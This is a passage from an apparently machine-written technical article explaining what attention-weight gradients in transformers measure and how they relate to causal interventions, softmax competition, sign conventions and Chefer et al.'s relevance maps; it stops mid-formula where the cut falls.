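# The gradient of a model's prediction with respect to its attention weights: what it measures and whether it shows the causal influence of tokens

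## Attention weights, gradients and causal influence: the basic ideas

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of pieces, such as words or small squares of an image, and repeatedly mixes information between them through an operation called attention. Large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. For each pair of pieces, the network computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one piece's content flows into the other. To explain why a transformer gave a particular answer, researchers often take the derivative of the answer's score with respect to the attention weights and draw the result as a map of the words or image regions that mattered. The derivative is precisely defined, but how much it reveals about cause and effect is less clear.

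Some papers call attention weights "attention values". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), for example, refers to a pairwise attention value between every two tokens. A gradient with respect to "attention values" in this sense is a gradient with respect to the attention weights, not the value vectors, which are a different part of attention. The model computes attention weights afresh for every input, so they are also not "weights" in the usual machine-learning sense of parameters fixed by training.

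### From tokens to a class score

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Their Vision Transformer turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the ViT-Base version) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.

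It also adds a classification token, which corresponds to no part of the image, to the front of the sequence. The vector at that position collects information from the patches as it passes through the network, and the model computes its answer from the final version of that vector alone. The answer is a set of class scores, also called logits, with one number per class that has not yet been converted to a probability. A language model that writes text usually has no classification token. Its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and it computes their scores from the vector at the last position of the prompt.

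In between come the attention heads. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the kind of head that most later work on explanation assumes. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The value vector holds the content that the position makes available to the others. Queries and keys determine where the content goes. For positions $i$ and $j$ the attention score is

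$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (Without the division, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, long vectors would give large scores, and the next step would barely respond to small changes in them.) The next step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, and so turns the scores into attention weights:

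$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights for each position $i$ are never negative and sum to one. The head's output for position $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Terminology also varies here. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, uses "attention score" for the number after the softmax.

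A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a single head, and the input is the three words "plot", "superb" and "slow". Let each value vector be just one number, and let the head's output at the classification token be the class score for "positive review". (The example ignores the classification token's attention to itself.)

| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value |
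| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plot | 1.79 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| superb | 1.10 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| slow | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The class score is 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. "Plot" has the largest attention weight, but "superb" adds twice as much to the score, and "slow" lowers it.

Real models have many layers, each with many parallel heads. ViT-Base, for example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. With 196 image patches and a classification token, each head has 197 × 197 attention weights, so the model computes about 5.6 million of them per image.

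Each attention layer adds its output to the vector already at each position instead of replacing that vector. The small feed-forward network that follows, which processes every position separately, does the same. This is called the residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at a position as a running sum of the original token and everything the earlier layers have added. Information can therefore travel up through the network at its own position without passing through attention. After the first layer or two, the vector at a word's position may also contain information about other words. In "not good", for example, a head in layer 1 may copy the negation into the position of "good". A head in layer 10 that attends to "good" then also picks up the negation, though its attention weight on "not" may be close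 to zero.

### What a derivative is, and how a model's software computes it

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) work through the function $y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. There $y$ is 11.652 and the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 5.5, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by about 0.055. Such estimates are accurate only near the starting point. If $x_1$ drops from 2 to 0.01, the derivative gives a predicted fall in $y$ of about 10.9, but the actual fall is 15.2. A gradient is the collection of these derivatives, one per quantity.

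The attention-weight gradient is the derivative of one class score with respect to one attention weight, with all other weights in that layer held fixed. It accounts for how a tiny change in that weight affects everything downstream, including the attention weights of later layers. In the film-review example, the gradient is 1 for "plot", 4 for "superb" and −2 for "slow", so adding 0.01 to only the weight on "slow" lowers the class score by 0.02.

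One could estimate these numbers by changing each weight slightly and running the model again, but ViT-Base would need millions of runs for a single image. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, avoids this. The software runs the model forward once and stores every intermediate result. It then works backwards from the class score, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how sensitive the score is to each stored result. One backward pass yields the derivative for every attention weight in every layer. According to Baydin and colleagues, this method typically takes two to three times as much computation as the original calculation, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it often takes four to five times as much. The main drawback is memory use, since the stored results have to stay available until the backward pass has used them.

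The gradient became popular as an explanation partly because it fixes two defects of raw attention maps, even though those maps take less compute to produce. Chefer and colleagues pointed out that a raw attention map is the same for every class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is also the map for "cat". Attention weights also have no sign, so a token that supports the answer and a token that counts against it can look equally important, as "superb" and "slow" might above. The gradient is calculated from one chosen class score, and it can be negative. Experiments had also added to doubts about raw attention, in a dispute that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. Researchers are still devising new ways to combine attention weights with gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026),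 for example, weights the attention maps by the full gradient in one version and by its absolute value in another.

### Causal influence, and three ways to test for it

A map can be specific to a class and carry a sign without being right about causes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods, warn that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. The usual way to establish a causal contribution is an intervention: someone sets a quantity to a new value, lets the model recompute everything that depends on it, and compares the new output with the old. Causal influence is the difference between the two outputs. The idea is older than neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which causes are handles for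 manipulating effects. In interpretability research, Zhang and colleagues write the definition as

$$\Delta F = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $F$ is an output such as a class score, $o$ is some quantity inside the model and $\tilde{o}$ is the value that the experimenter forces on it. The $do$ marks an active change, as opposed to merely observing inputs for which $o$ happens to have that value. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) draws the same line between information that a researcher can observe in a model's activations (its internal numbers) and information the model causally uses.

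On this definition, the attention-weight gradient is more than a correlation, because it gives the exact rate at which the prediction responds to an extremely small intervention on one weight, with the rest of its layer frozen. For larger changes it gives only an estimate, and Zhang and colleagues note that the error grows roughly with the square of the change. But there are several different interventions that could test whether a word mattered, and most of them are neither small nor confined to one weight.

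An experimenter can change an attention weight while keeping the input and the value vectors fixed, so that only the amount of each value vector the head takes changes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of tokens that attract large amounts of attention, calls this an intervention on routing and distinguishes it from an intervention on the content being routed. If the experimenter sets a weight to zero, the others no longer sum to one. The experimenter can leave them that way, which matches how the gradient is calculated, with the other weights held fixed, or scale them up until they sum to one, as that study does.

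Removing or replacing a token changes the input before the first layer, so the model recomputes every attention score, value vector and later layer. This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask which words a decision depended on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this kind of change separately from changes to internal activations, but counts both as interventions.

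To swap an internal activation, an experimenter keeps the input fixed, overwrites one vector partway through the computation (such as a value vector or the output of a whole head), and lets the remaining layers run. The replacement may be zero, an average over other inputs, or the vector computed at the same place for a different input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both zeros and averages on selected heads. It cautions that a successful replacement shows an effect within the full model, whose other parts are still running, and does not prove that those heads could produce the effect alone.

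In the film-review example, the measured effect of the word "plot" depends on the intervention. Setting its attention weight to zero while leaving the other two unchanged lowers the class score from 1.6 to 1.0, which suggests that "plot" supports the positive verdict. Deleting the word from the input raises the score to 2.5, because the softmax shares its weight between the remaining words, which now have 0.75 and 0.25. By this test, "plot" counts against the verdict. Keeping the weight at 0.6 but swapping in the value vector from another review that has "acting" in the same place doesn't change the score if that value is also 1, so here "plot" makes no difference. All three results are valid, but the gradient for "plot", which is 1, predicts the first exactly and gets the direction of the second wrong.

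With several layers, the answers can differ even more. For example, the layer-10 head gets its information about "not" from the position of "good", so zeroing its weight on "not" would do almost nothing, while deleting "not" from the sentence could reverse the prediction.

Interventions can also mislead, because overwriting a vector can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many intervention methods. Sometimes the departure from normal states is harmless because later layers ignore it. It is worse when the unnatural state produces the expected output through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to detect such cases. Deleting a word or blacking out an image patch carries a similar risk, since the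 model may have seen few inputs like that in training.

Still, an intervention measures a change that actually happened, so it is the natural way to test a method that only predicts one. If a gradient-based map marks a token as important for a class, we can alter the attention to that token, the token itself, or the activations computed from it, and check whether the class score changes in the direction and roughly by the amount the map implies. We should test these changes separately, because the map may be reliable for some and not for others.

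## What the derivative measures: a mathematical analysis

Before we can check a gradient-based map against an intervention, we need to know which intervention's effect the map estimates. A short calculation shows that multiplying the attention-weight gradient by the attention weight estimates the effect of one rather unusual change to the model, and that the sign of this estimate depends partly on an arbitrary choice in how the model is written down.

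### The gradient as a dot product

Take one attention head and one position $i$ that reads from the others. As before, the head's output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention. Let $y$ be the class score. The weight $a_{ij}$ can affect $y$ only through $o_i$, and raising it by a small amount adds that amount of $v_j$ to $o_i$. By the chain rule, the attention-weight gradient, which we can call $g_{ij}$, is

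$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

*FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a fast way to compute attention, derives the same expression with the training loss in place of the class score.

The first factor, $\partial y / \partial o_i$, is a vector with as many entries as the head's output (64 in ViT-Base). It points in the direction in which a small change to the output would raise the class score fastest. The second factor is the value vector at position $j$, which holds the content the head reads from there. The gradient is the dot product of the two, so it measures how strongly the content at $j$, read at $i$ by this head, points towards a higher class score. It is positive if the content points towards a higher score, negative if it points towards a lower one, and zero if the two vectors are at right angles. The gradient also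 grows with the length of the value vector, so a long value vector can have a large gradient even when it is poorly aligned.

The attention weight doesn't appear in the formula, so a token with a weight of 0.0001 can have the same gradient as the token with the largest weight. For the low-weight token, the gradient measures how fast the class score would change if the weight increased. This is a good reason to multiply the gradient by the weight before drawing a map.

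FlashAttention also makes these gradients harder to obtain, because it saves memory by never storing the full matrix of attention weights. During the backward pass, it recomputes the weights in small blocks, uses the gradients of each block, and discards both. Plotting these gradients as a map therefore requires recomputing them or switching to a slower implementation.

### Gradient times attention as a prediction

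Setting an attention weight $a_{ij}$ to zero changes it by $-a_{ij}$. If the gradient $g_{ij}$ stayed constant over that change, the class score would fall by $a_{ij}\, g_{ij}$. Gradient times attention is therefore a first-order estimate of how much the class score drops when the head stops attending to token $j$ and its other attention weights stay the same.

Consider a head that reads three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the class score is the head's output measured along one fixed direction, and its gradients with respect to the three weights are 4, 3 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to the class score of 2.7. Each product is exactly the drop in the score when that weight is set to zero.

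The estimate is exact here because everything after the head is linear. In a real transformer, the feed-forward networks, normalisation steps and softmaxes of later layers are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a later unit passes on only the amount by which the head's output exceeds 2. The class score is now 0.7, and all three gradients are the same as before, since the unit is active and its slope is 1. The predicted drops for the first two tokens are still 2.0 and 0.9, but zeroing either weight takes the head's output below 2, so the actual drop is 0.7 in both cases. The predicted rise of 0.2 for the third token is still exactly right. The estimate can also be too small. Where the function is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero even if a large change in the weight would alter the score.

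### How the softmax makes tokens compete

In normal operation a head can't stop reading one token without reading others more, because the softmax makes the weights for each position sum to one. To see what this does to the derivative, fix the reading position and drop the index $i$. Raising the attention score $s_j$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises the weight $a_j$ by $a_j(1 - a_j)\varepsilon$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ by $a_j a_k \varepsilon$. Adding up the effects on the class score gives

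$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j (g_j - m), \qquad m = \sum_k a_k g_k$$

The quantity $m$ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients. Increasing token $j$'s attention score raises the prediction for the class only if the token's gradient is above this average. A positive gradient is not enough, because the extra weight is taken from other tokens, whose gradients may be larger.

In the example, $m$ is 2.7. Raising the second token's score by 0.01 raises its weight by 0.0021 and lowers the first token's weight by 0.0015 and the third's by 0.0006. The class score gains 0.0063 from the second token's added weight and 0.0006 from the third's reduced weight, but loses 0.0060 from the first's reduced weight, so the net gain is only 0.0009.

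These formulas are a routine part of training. FlashAttention computes $m$ as the dot product of $\partial y/\partial o_i$ with the head's output, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a very low-precision version that uses the same shortcut. Once the attention-weight gradients are available, getting the score gradients takes almost no extra computation.

A related formula covers the complete removal of a token from the head's view, with the remaining weights scaled up to sum to one. It comes from work on saving memory. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and engineers would like to delete the ones that matter least. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove that deleting token $j$ shifts the head's output by exactly $\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}(o - v_j)$. If everything after the head is linear, the class score therefore falls by

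$$\frac{a_j (g_j - m)}{1 - a_j}$$

This is the score gradient divided by $1 - a_j$, so the two are almost equal for tokens with small weights. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives the same formula for the change in output and interprets it to mean that a token is important to a head only if it gets a fair amount of attention and its value vector differs from what the head would output without it.

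| Token | Weight | Gradient | Gradient times attention | Score gradient | Drop after removal and rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.74 | −0.93 |

According to gradient times attention, the second token is clearly important and the third hardly matters. But removing the second token barely changes the class score, while removing the third raises it by 0.93. The second token's content helps only slightly more than the average of what the head reads.

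The gradient and the drop from deleting a word can also have opposite signs. In the film-review example of the previous section, "plot" had a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 1, and the average was 1.6. The formula gives a drop of 0.6 × (1 − 1.6) / 0.4 = −0.9, which matches the rise from 1.6 to 2.5 when we deleted the word.

The gap is widest for attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention while often contributing little content. *BEFT* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2025), a study of how to retrain language models efficiently, shows an example in OPT-1.3B, where heads in many layers put most of their weight on the first token of a test sentence. Suppose that such a token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero, and that the only other token has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 10. The class score is then 1. Gradient times attention is zero for the sink, which is correct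 if we set its weight to zero and leave the other weight unchanged. If we instead remove the sink and rescale, the other token's weight rises to 1 and the class score rises to 10. The attention-weight gradient does not measure how much the sink reduced the head's output by taking weight from the other token.

The score gradient is not a better measure in general. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, analyse a case where it fails. Two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight and a value of zero. The first two tokens' attention-weight gradients are both 1, equal to the attention-weighted average, so their score gradients are zero. Removing either token alone doesn't change the output, because its weight moves to the other token, which has the same value. But removing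 both would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Gradient times attention gives each token 0.5, which seems a fair split. Edin and colleagues prove that the score gradient must be small whenever all the tokens with substantial weights have similar attention-weight gradients, however large those gradients are.

The effects of removing tokens individually also don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing the table's second and third tokens one at a time changes the class score by −0.13 and +0.93, a total of about +0.80. Removing both leaves only the first token and raises the score from 2.7 to 4, a change of +1.3. The results differ because the total weight removed appears in the denominator of the general formula in *DropKV*. Per-token scores can't capture this, however they are defined.

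### Why the sign is partly a convention

Because the attention weights sum to one, adding the same vector $c$ to every value vector adds exactly $c$ to the head's output, however the head distributes its attention. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) makes this point about the value bias, a constant that many transformers add to all value vectors. Huang and colleagues show that the output bias, a constant added after the attention step, can have the same effect. When they retrained only the value biases of OPT-1.3B on a sentiment task, average accuracy over five runs was 93.1%, and retraining only the output biases gave 93.0%.

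So we can add $c$ to all the value vectors, subtract its effect from the output bias, and have a model that gives the same output for every possible input. Its attention-weight gradients are different, though. Each becomes

$$g_{ij}' = g_{ij} + \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot c$$

and the added term is the same for all tokens that position $i$ reads. By choosing $c$, we can shift the whole row up or down as far as we like.

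Suppose we subtract 3.5 from each gradient in the three-token example and add 3.5 to the bias. The class score is still 2.7, but the gradients are now 0.5, −0.5 and −4.5 instead of 4, 3 and −1, and the products are 0.25, −0.15 and −0.9. The second token's contribution changes from positive to negative, so a method that clips negative values would show the token in the first version and hide it in the second. The two versions always produce the same outputs, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either.

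The derivative is correct in both versions. Zeroing the second weight lowers the class score by 0.9 in the first version and raises it by 0.15 in the second, matching the respective products. The intervention itself depends on the convention. Zeroing a weight without rescaling the others replaces the token's content with a vector of zeros, and the effect of that vector on the rest of the model depends on how much of the constant part is in the output bias.

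Some language models, such as LLaMA 2, have no bias terms in their attention layers. This fixes the zero point of their value vectors, but it isn't obvious that zero is therefore a meaningful baseline. One could shift all the value vectors in a layer by the same amount and add a bias that cancels the shift, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged.

Differences between two gradients in the same row do not depend on the convention. The average $m$ shifts along with the gradients, so $g_j - m$ stays the same. The score gradients and the effects of removal with rescaling are therefore unchanged too. In the shifted version of the example, $m$ is −0.8, and the three values of $g_j - m$ are still 1.3, 0.3 and −3.7.

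Researchers who model DNA have met the same problem at the input of their networks. They encode each position in a sequence as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the others. Because the four numbers always sum to one, the training data don't constrain how the network responds when all four increase together, and the part of the gradient in that direction is arbitrary. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part by subtracting the mean of the four gradients from each one.

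They trained several networks, each 50 times from different random starting values, on artificial sequences with known patterns planted in them. The correction consistently brought the gradient maps closer to these patterns. At about 20–40% of positions, the original gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the directions that keep the sum at one. The corrections were largest where all four gradients had the same sign, which resembles a row of attention weights in which every token seems to support the class.

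Physicists call a change in a model's parameters that leaves all its predictions unchanged a gauge freedom, and some biologists have adopted the term. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* shows one model of how a bacterial protein binds to DNA in three conventions. In one, the parameters at each position sum to zero. In another, they measure differences from a natural reference sequence. A companion paper, *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, traces the freedom to the fact that the features at each position always add up to a constant, which is also the cause in attention.

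Subtracting an average removes the dependence on convention, but the result depends on which average is used. Majdandzic and colleagues use the plain average, while the softmax formula contains the weighted one. The word "plot" has a gradient of 1. The plain average over the three words is also 1 and the weighted average is 1.6, so the corrected gradient is 0 with the plain average and −0.6 with the weighted one. Subtracting the plain average corresponds to taking the extra weight for a token equally from all positions. Subtracting the weighted average corresponds to taking it from them in proportion to their present weights, which is closer to how a transformer behaves, since a change in one attention score moves the other weights in this way.

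Other explanation methods have a similar weakness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two image classifiers with identical predictions, one taking pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients with respect to the pixels are the same, but multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gives different saliency maps. The weakness is more serious for attention, because the shift changes the gradient even before any multiplication.

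Some rewritings of the model leave the attention-weight gradient unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines changes of scale: doubling all of a head's value vectors and halving the matrix that processes its output preserves the model's function but changes the gradients of the model's parameters. The attention-weight gradient does not change, because one factor in its dot product doubles while the other halves.

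### What the derivative leaves out

Replacing a word changes much more than the attention weights from other positions to it, so the gradient with respect to those weights does not measure several of the ways the word affects the class score.

Replacing a word changes its value vector. The derivative of the class score with respect to that vector is $\sum_i a_{ij}\, \partial y/\partial o_i$, summed over all positions $i$ that attend to the word. The gradient $g_{ij}$ is computed from the old value vector, so it can't account for the new one. Gradient times attention does cover the special case of replacing the value vector with zeros, since this has the same immediate effect on the head as zeroing the weight.

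The new word also has a new key, which changes the attention scores of every position that attends to it. The softmax then changes the weights of all the other tokens. The effect per unit of score is $a_j(g_j - m)$, not $g_j$, so it can be tiny or have the opposite sign from $g_j$. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the effect almost disappears. At a weight of 0.99, raising the score by 0.01 raises the weight by only about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues observed that attention in the models they examined was generally sharp and sparse, which makes most entries of the softmax's derivative close to zero. Some methods for explaining transformers treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass and so ignore this effect. Edin and colleagues warn that this may discard crucial information.

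The word's position also has a query, which determines what information the position takes from the rest of the text. Replacing "not" with "very" could change which words that information comes from, and so change the input to later layers.

The residual connection bypasses attention. In an image classifier that decides from the classification token, information from a patch must pass through attention at least once to reach the decision. In a language model that predicts the next token from the last position, the last word of the prompt can influence the answer without going through attention, and no attention-weight gradient captures that contribution. Chefer and colleagues allow for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix to each layer's map, which gives every position a fixed score of 1 for keeping its own content. This keeps a token that stays in place from dropping out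 of the map, but the fixed score doesn't measure how much the residual connection carried.

Even if we could ignore all these routes, the gradient would be about positions rather than words. In the "not good" example of the previous section, a large gradient for attention to the position of "good" in layer 10 could be due to either word. To connect the gradient to input words, a method has to trace the content back through the earlier layers. Rollout, for example, does this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, and that it often highlights irrelevant tokens. Their method also multiplies one matrix per layer, but each matrix includes gradient information.

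Adding up gradient times attention over the layers has a different problem, double counting, because the gradient for an early layer already includes the effect of later layers. If all the information behind a class score of 2.7 passes through two linear attention layers in turn, the products in each layer add up to 2.7, so the sum over both layers is 5.4, twice the actual score.

### A one-layer model in closed form

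For a small enough model, we can write down the full derivative with respect to a word and see what share of it comes from the attention-weight gradient. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a sentiment classifier with one multi-head attention layer and a linear step that turns the output at the classification token into a score. The model has no residual connection or feed-forward network.

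Let $e_j$ be the embedding of word $j$, the vector that represents the word and its position before the attention layer. For a single head, their result in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j} = a_j W_v^\top u + \frac{a_j (g_j - m)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q$$

where $u$ is the direction that raises the class score, $q$ is the query of the classification token, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the route through the word's content. The second is the route through its key, and it contains the softmax formula from above.

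A popular method called gradient times input takes the dot product of this derivative with the embedding itself. With all biases at zero, as Lopardo and colleagues assume, the result simplifies to

$$e_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j} = a_j g_j + a_j (g_j - m)\, s_j$$

In this model, gradient times input is the sum of gradient times attention and a second term, the score gradient multiplied by the attention score. If a word's content contributes nothing, then $g_j = 0$ and gradient times attention is zero for that word. The second term is generally not zero, because the word still takes attention away from the others.

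Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that works by intervention. It replaces many random subsets of the words with a placeholder, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula that gives each word a coefficient. For long documents in which no word occurs twice, they derive the approximation

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_j g_j - a_j' g_j'\right)$$

averaged over the heads. Here $a_j'$ and $g_j'$ are the attention weight and gradient for the placeholder in the same position, with the weight computed as if the entire document consisted of placeholders. On a review of 99 tokens, the formula closely matched the coefficients that LIME produced.

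In a one-layer model, gradient times attention agrees, up to a constant factor, with the effect of replacing words with a placeholder, provided that the placeholder's own contribution is near zero. This agreement is probably the best theoretical case for using gradient times attention as a causal measure. If the placeholder does contribute something, one has to subtract it, so Lopardo and colleagues advise choosing its embedding carefully.

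The dependence on convention limits when the approximation holds. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so adding a constant to every value vector can't change any word's coefficient, but it changes the right-hand side of the approximation whenever the word and the placeholder get different amounts of attention. The approximation should therefore be good only if those amounts are similar or if the head's average contribution $m$ is small. A small $m$ is plausible for this classifier, since the analysis assumes that padding fills most of the input window, but there is no reason to expect it of every head in a large model.

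Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than raw attention weights, partly because the weights don't reflect what the last layer does with the content. In one of their examples, every method rated the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. The average and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike all the other methods. The analysis covers only a single layer, and Lopardo and colleagues list deeper models, residual connections and further non-linear steps as future work.

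### Class score or probability as the target

So far $y$ has been the class score. One could also differentiate the probability that the model assigns to the class, which it gets by applying another softmax to all the class scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare the two. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $x$ is any quantity inside the model, such as an attention weight, their formula is equivalent to

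$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1 - p_c)\left[\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x}\right]$$

The bracket contains the gradient of the class score minus the probability-weighted average of the rival classes' score gradients. The factor in front is 0.25 when $p_c$ is 0.5, about 0.01 when $p_c$ is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when $p_c$ is 0.9999. When the model is almost certain, the probability gradient is therefore close to zero, which is the usual argument for using class scores instead.

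The factor is the same for every attention weight, which weakens the argument. It cancels when people rescale a map so that its largest entry is 1, as they often do for display. The factor matters when someone averages gradients over many inputs, because confident predictions then contribute almost nothing, or when the gradients become too small for the computer's precision.

Taking the derivative of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, removes the factor and leaves only the bracket. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a model's predictions back to its training data, uses the log-odds for a similar reason. The gradient of the usual training loss shrinks towards zero as the model grows confident, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the class scores doesn't. Lerma and Lucas tried the logarithm of the probability and found maps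 that mostly looked the same as those for the probability. This is expected for a single gradient map, since the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_c$.

The subtraction inside the bracket makes a bigger difference. Suppose a patch of fur in a photograph raises the class scores for "dog" and "cat" equally, and no other class is likely. The gradient of the "dog" score is large at this patch, but the probability of "dog" doesn't depend on the patch. The patch may help explain why both scores are high, but it can't explain why "dog" scores higher than "cat". *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method for images. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class-score map for the chosen class and those for the other classes.

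Gradients of class scores also depend on a convention, because adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the gradients without changing the softmax probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the class scores can therefore be given almost any gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by modifying an image classifier so that a term depending on one corner of its last image layer is added to every class score. The change badly distorts the Grad-CAM heatmaps for class scores but leaves the probabilities, and the heatmaps based on them, unchanged.

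Such a term would add the same number to an attention weight's gradient for every class, and that number could differ between weights. This freedom is larger than the one in the value vectors, which can only shift a whole row together. It is less clear how much it matters for models that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why class-score gradients usually look sensible even though training doesn't force them to. They suggest that the scores of ordinary classifiers also happen to reflect how typical an image is of its class. In their experiments, gradient maps became more informative when training strengthened this property and less informative when training weakened it. A class-score gradient may therefore partly measure how typical the input looks, as well as what separates one class from another.

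Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but accept class scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. For attention-weight gradients, the log-odds or the difference between two class scores seems better than either, since these avoid the vanishing factor and cancel any term that all classes share. The same choice arises when measuring the effect of an intervention. For tests that delete pixels to evaluate a map, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend checking the change in probability or accuracy as well as the change in class score, because the score may drop only because the damaged image no longer looks like a typical member of any class.

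## Why negative values are set to zero, and what that discards

Gradient times attention can be positive or negative, but the best-known maps built from it contain no negative numbers. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf established this practice with two methods, published in 2020 and 2021. Both set negative values to zero within each head of each layer, then multiply the layers together. Setting negative values to zero makes the maps cleaner and improves some test results, but it also hides tokens that count against the class. After the multiplication, the numbers no longer estimate the effect of any particular change to the model.

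### The first method: gradient times relevance

The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues begins by computing a relevance score for every attention weight. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the class being explained and passes this backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its value, ignoring negative contributions. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they get 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of the unit's relevance. This procedure, called layer-wise relevance propagation, is older than the transformer and keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer.

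Residual connections, which add two vectors, and attention, which multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, make relevance propagation harder to apply to transformers. Both operations can produce relevance values that are negative and very large. Suppose two paths carry 100 and −99, and their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1. The paths then get relevances of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale such pairs so that neither total exceeds the original relevance, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497 here. This keeps the values small, but it gives the second path positive relevance even though that path lowered the sum.

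The remaining steps combine the relevance scores with gradients. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $G^{(\ell,h)}$ be the matrix of attention-weight gradients and $R^{(\ell,h)}$ the matrix of relevance scores. With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, where layer $L$ is nearest the output, the method computes

$$M^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left[G^{(\ell,h)} \odot R^{(\ell,h)}\right]^+$$

$$C = (I + M^{(L)})(I + M^{(L-1)}) \cdots (I + M^{(1)})$$

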